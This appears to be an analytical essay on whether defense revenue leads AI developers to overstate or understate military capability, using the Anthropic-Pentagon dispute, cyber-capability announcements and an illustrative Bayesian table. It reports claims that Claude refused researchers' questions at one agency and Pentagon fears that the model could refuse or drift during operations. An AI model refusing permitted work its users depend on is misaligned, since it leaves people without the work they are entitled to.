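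His case against mass surveillance depended on AI giving government agencies a large uplift. He argued that powerful AI can assemble scattered records of people's movements, web browsing and associations into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". This is compatible with the low estimate for weapons because surveillance can still be useful with more errors. A system that profiled 100 million people and got 5 percent of them wrong would still have accurate profiles of 95 million.

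Amodei therefore refused one use because the models weren't good enough and another partly because they were too good. A developer that always understated or always overstated its models' abilities would be unlikely to give both reasons in one document. But both estimates supported limits that Anthropic wanted to keep.

### What the reliability statement cost

The reliability statement gave a low estimate of military uplift and was accompanied by the loss of a customer. Amodei expected the loss because Hegseth had made his threat two days earlier.

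The court record makes it possible to compare what a developer told the Pentagon in private with what it said publicly, which is usually impossible. Amodei had explained in the emails that Anthropic believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. In January he wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He repeated the reliability claim after the government had penalized the company, in a statement quoted by TechCentral.ie. The claim was the same in private and in public, and before and after Anthropic lost the business. This is evidence against a bias that depends on the audience or the contract, but because the claim included no number, the estimate behind it could have changed without the wording changing.

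Anthropic's loss of its Pentagon business is weaker evidence of candor than it first appears. The company lost the business because it refused a contract term, and it had moral as well as technical reasons to refuse. It told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Once it had decided to refuse on principle, it risked little more by adding that its models were unreliable, and doing so made the refusal sound like engineering advice. A developer would give better evidence of candor if it accepted every lawful use and then told the Pentagon that its model wasn't good enough for one of them.

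Amodei's claim also covered "frontier AI systems" in general, including those of rivals that stood to take over the work. In an internal memo on 27 February, which The Information later published, he dismissed the safety measures in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". A company about to lose a customer has a reason to belittle its replacement. So his claim about frontier AI is good evidence that Anthropic wasn't inflating its estimate to keep the contract, but weaker evidence that the estimate was accurate.

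Proving the claim an understatement would require a frontier model that performed well enough in a realistic weapons test. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael publicly responded by calling Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally. This response attacked Amodei's motives and did not address the error rate. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Such joint research might have produced the missing measurement.

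### The Pentagon's claims about Claude

Pentagon officials' own claims changed quickly. On 24 February Hegseth praised the model and threatened to use a law that would have treated it as essential. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". He wrote that the company could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could "drift" as Anthropic added data. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin found this email hard to reconcile with the memo.

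The shift was in the Pentagon's stated trust in Anthropic, and it looks tailored to the audience, since the memo had to justify a designation and the email had to close a deal. The Pentagon seems to have kept a high opinion of how well Claude worked. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the negotiations over limits, its government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance, and Lin treated this as undisputed.

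A capable model that its supplier might withdraw can be more worrying than a mediocre one, because soldiers come to depend on it. According to Steptoe, the Pentagon told the appeals court that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations, and the majority found the concern reasonable. A writer for Lawfare also granted that, from the government's perspective, there were some concerning questions about the reliability of Claude's vendor. The Pentagon was therefore assuming that Claude mattered to operations, but dependence is not a measure of uplift, since an army can depend on a tool that is only slightly better than the one it replaced.

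The technical claims in Michael's memo held up less well. The government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that it can't reach or change a model after deployment, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The appeals court still thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

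The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, the government version used by the Pentagon. If it was the same incident, the court treated the commercial model's refusals as evidence about a different version, although Anthropic's willingness to build refusals into any model may still have been relevant.

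Michael was still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk on 20 November, the day after its stock market debut. He told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That list differs from the two limits Lin described, and it may refer to other versions of the terms. Either way, he was complaining about what Anthropic allowed, not how well Claude performed.

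The government meanwhile remained interested in Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing it outside the company. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Lin cited news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA were already deploying the model. In May Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch software flaws.

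Michael's remark is useful evidence because it went against his side's interest. The Pentagon was defending its exclusion of Anthropic in court, and calling the company's models replaceable would have helped its case. However, he gave no figure, and an official who wants a larger cyber budget also gains from describing a dramatic new threat.

The Pentagon may already have better evidence. Anthropic told the court that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real work before approving it for operations. They compare its behavior with other models' behavior and with human responses, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. The results could provide a human baseline and the independent estimate needed to calculate a signed error. Even an unclassified summary would let outsiders check whether Anthropic overstated or understated Claude's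 value to planners.

### Cyber claims with and without a contract

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking ability on 7 April, five weeks after the designation. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability in September, about six months after signing its classified contract. Both companies described their models as extremely capable and restricted access to them, although Anthropic had lost most of its Pentagon business and OpenAI had gained some.

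Revenue alone doesn't easily explain this pattern. If contracts made developers understate uplift, OpenAI should have been reluctant to give its model the highest rating, and if holding contracts made them overstate it, Anthropic should have been more modest after losing its own. The simplest explanation is that both models were very good at hacking, which the British government's tests support. Two announcements can't rule out a moderate bias, though, because OpenAI could have somewhat exaggerated its model's hacking ability even though it was the best the company had ever built.

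Hope of regaining contracts could also explain Anthropic's behavior. In his February statement, Amodei had asked the Pentagon to reconsider, and Michael's email suggested that it might. Lin temporarily blocked the designation in her case on 26 March, 12 days before the Mythos announcement. Anthropic also committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers, which is a sensible way to win those customers back. Expected defense revenue may therefore have influenced Anthropic even while it was receiving very little. In that case, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot be compared as a company with the incentive and a company without it.

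There are reasons to doubt that this hope explains much. Anthropic could have regained the contracts more directly by accepting the Pentagon's terms, but it didn't. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, so the company's legal position was poor. Mythos also had a much larger civilian market. Anthropic must have begun developing the model well before the March designation, since training a frontier model usually takes months. The dispute could have influenced how Anthropic presented the model, but it could hardly have affected how good the model was.

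Anthropic's warnings about AI may even have made its contracts harder to regain. In November, a Trump-aligned think tank urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

A cleaner comparison would need a developer with an equally capable model and no interest in military customers. That rules out OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, which have all sought such customers.

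### A Bayesian comparison

Bayes' rule shows how much these observations should change the probability of each hypothesis. It multiplies each starting probability by how likely each observation would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

The three hypotheses are that defense revenue makes developers understate military uplift, that it makes them overstate it, and that it has no net effect. This analysis treats them as equally likely at the start. The likelihoods in the table are invented for illustration, and readers can substitute their own.

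| Observation | Understatement | Overstatement | No net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic calls frontier models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, with its contract at risk | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic announces Mythos's cyber power after losing Pentagon business | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" while holding a classified contract | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Neither company's framework has a threshold for conventional weapons | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
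| Product of the four | 0.015 | 0.0114 | 0.057 |
| Resulting probability | 18% | 14% | 68% |

The reliability statement counts mainly against overstatement, because a developer that exaggerates to win sales would rarely give a low estimate that could lose one. It gets only 0.3 under understatement because a developer that understates uplift to protect revenue would give a low estimate, but not one that could lose a sale. The Mythos announcement fits understatement fairly well, since a developer that had been understating uplift to protect a contract could stop once the contract was gone. OpenAI's rating is the strongest evidence against understatement. The missing thresholds again make almost no difference.

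The most disputable number is the 0.2 likelihood given to the Mythos announcement under overstatement. It assumes that only existing contracts tempt a developer to exaggerate. If the hope of regaining contracts is just as tempting, an exaggerating developer would probably have made the announcement, and 0.8 would be more reasonable. That raises the product for overstatement from 0.0114 to 0.0456 and its probability from 14 to 39 percent. "No net effect" falls from 68 to 48 percent but remains the most likely. Even a likelihood of 1 would make overstatement only about as probable as "no net effect".

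A second change would reverse the order. Suppose Anthropic would have rejected the autonomous weapons clause on principle and cited reliability whatever it thought of the models. The likelihood of its statement under overstatement would then rise from 0.1 to 0.3, about the same as under the other two hypotheses.

The low probability of understatement is no more reliable. OpenAI may have expected outside testers to discover what Astra could do, which would have made a low rating embarrassing even for a developer that preferred one. If the chance that such a developer would still give the rating OpenAI gave is 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the other original numbers stay the same, the probability of understatement more than doubles.

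| Assumptions | Understatement | Overstatement | No net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | 18% | 14% | 68% |
| Hope of regaining contracts also tempts developers to exaggerate | 13% | 39% | 48% |
| The same, and Anthropic would have cited unreliability in any case | 7% | 66% | 27% |
| Original numbers, but OpenAI expected outsiders to find out | 40% | 10% | 50% |

So the public record on these two companies can support "probably no net effect" or "probably overstatement", depending on two judgments about motive that nobody has been able to check, and anyone who reports a confident verdict from it is assuming those judgments.

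The calculation also treats the observations as independent, which they probably aren't. OpenAI had five months to watch how customers and officials reacted to Mythos before it announced Astra's rating. If it was partly following Anthropic's example, the two announcements together are weaker evidence than the table shows. The table also has no column for a developer that gives buyers high estimates and regulators low ones. Outsiders have seen some of Anthropic's private emails with the Pentagon, but to judge that possibility they would need OpenAI's as well, and both companies' private briefings to regulators.

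### Google and xAI

The tests are harder to apply to Google and xAI. One clue is that Hegseth told Amodei in their meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors that "have never raised" Anthropic's concerns.

If that was true of Google and xAI, it could indicate overstatement. Amodei's claim about reliability covered all frontier systems, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar models. A developer that knows its model has this weakness and doesn't tell a buyer is withholding a low estimate that might lose a sale. But Hegseth said it while bargaining with Anthropic and had a reason to make the company feel isolated. The other vendors may also have believed that their models were ready, or expected the Pentagon to do its own testing.

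Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The brief is evidence of what those employees thought about the designation, but it doesn't establish what their employers told the Pentagon.

Google and xAI would be a better pair than Anthropic and OpenAI for testing the effect of revenue. The US government supplied about a fifth of the 2025 revenue of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The yearly ceiling of Google's 2025 agreement was less than 0.03 percent of its parent company's revenue. If defense revenue biases estimates, the bias should be larger at xAI. An independent tester could check this by computing signed errors for Grok and Gemini on the same military tasks.

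Testing whether xAI is more biased than Google requires a dated claim from each company about a specific military task. These claims are most likely to appear in the risk forecasts that both companies must give the Pentagon, and in their classified contracts, which the government had not released by September 2026. Without such claims, the only evidence that xAI is more biased is its owner's larger government revenue.
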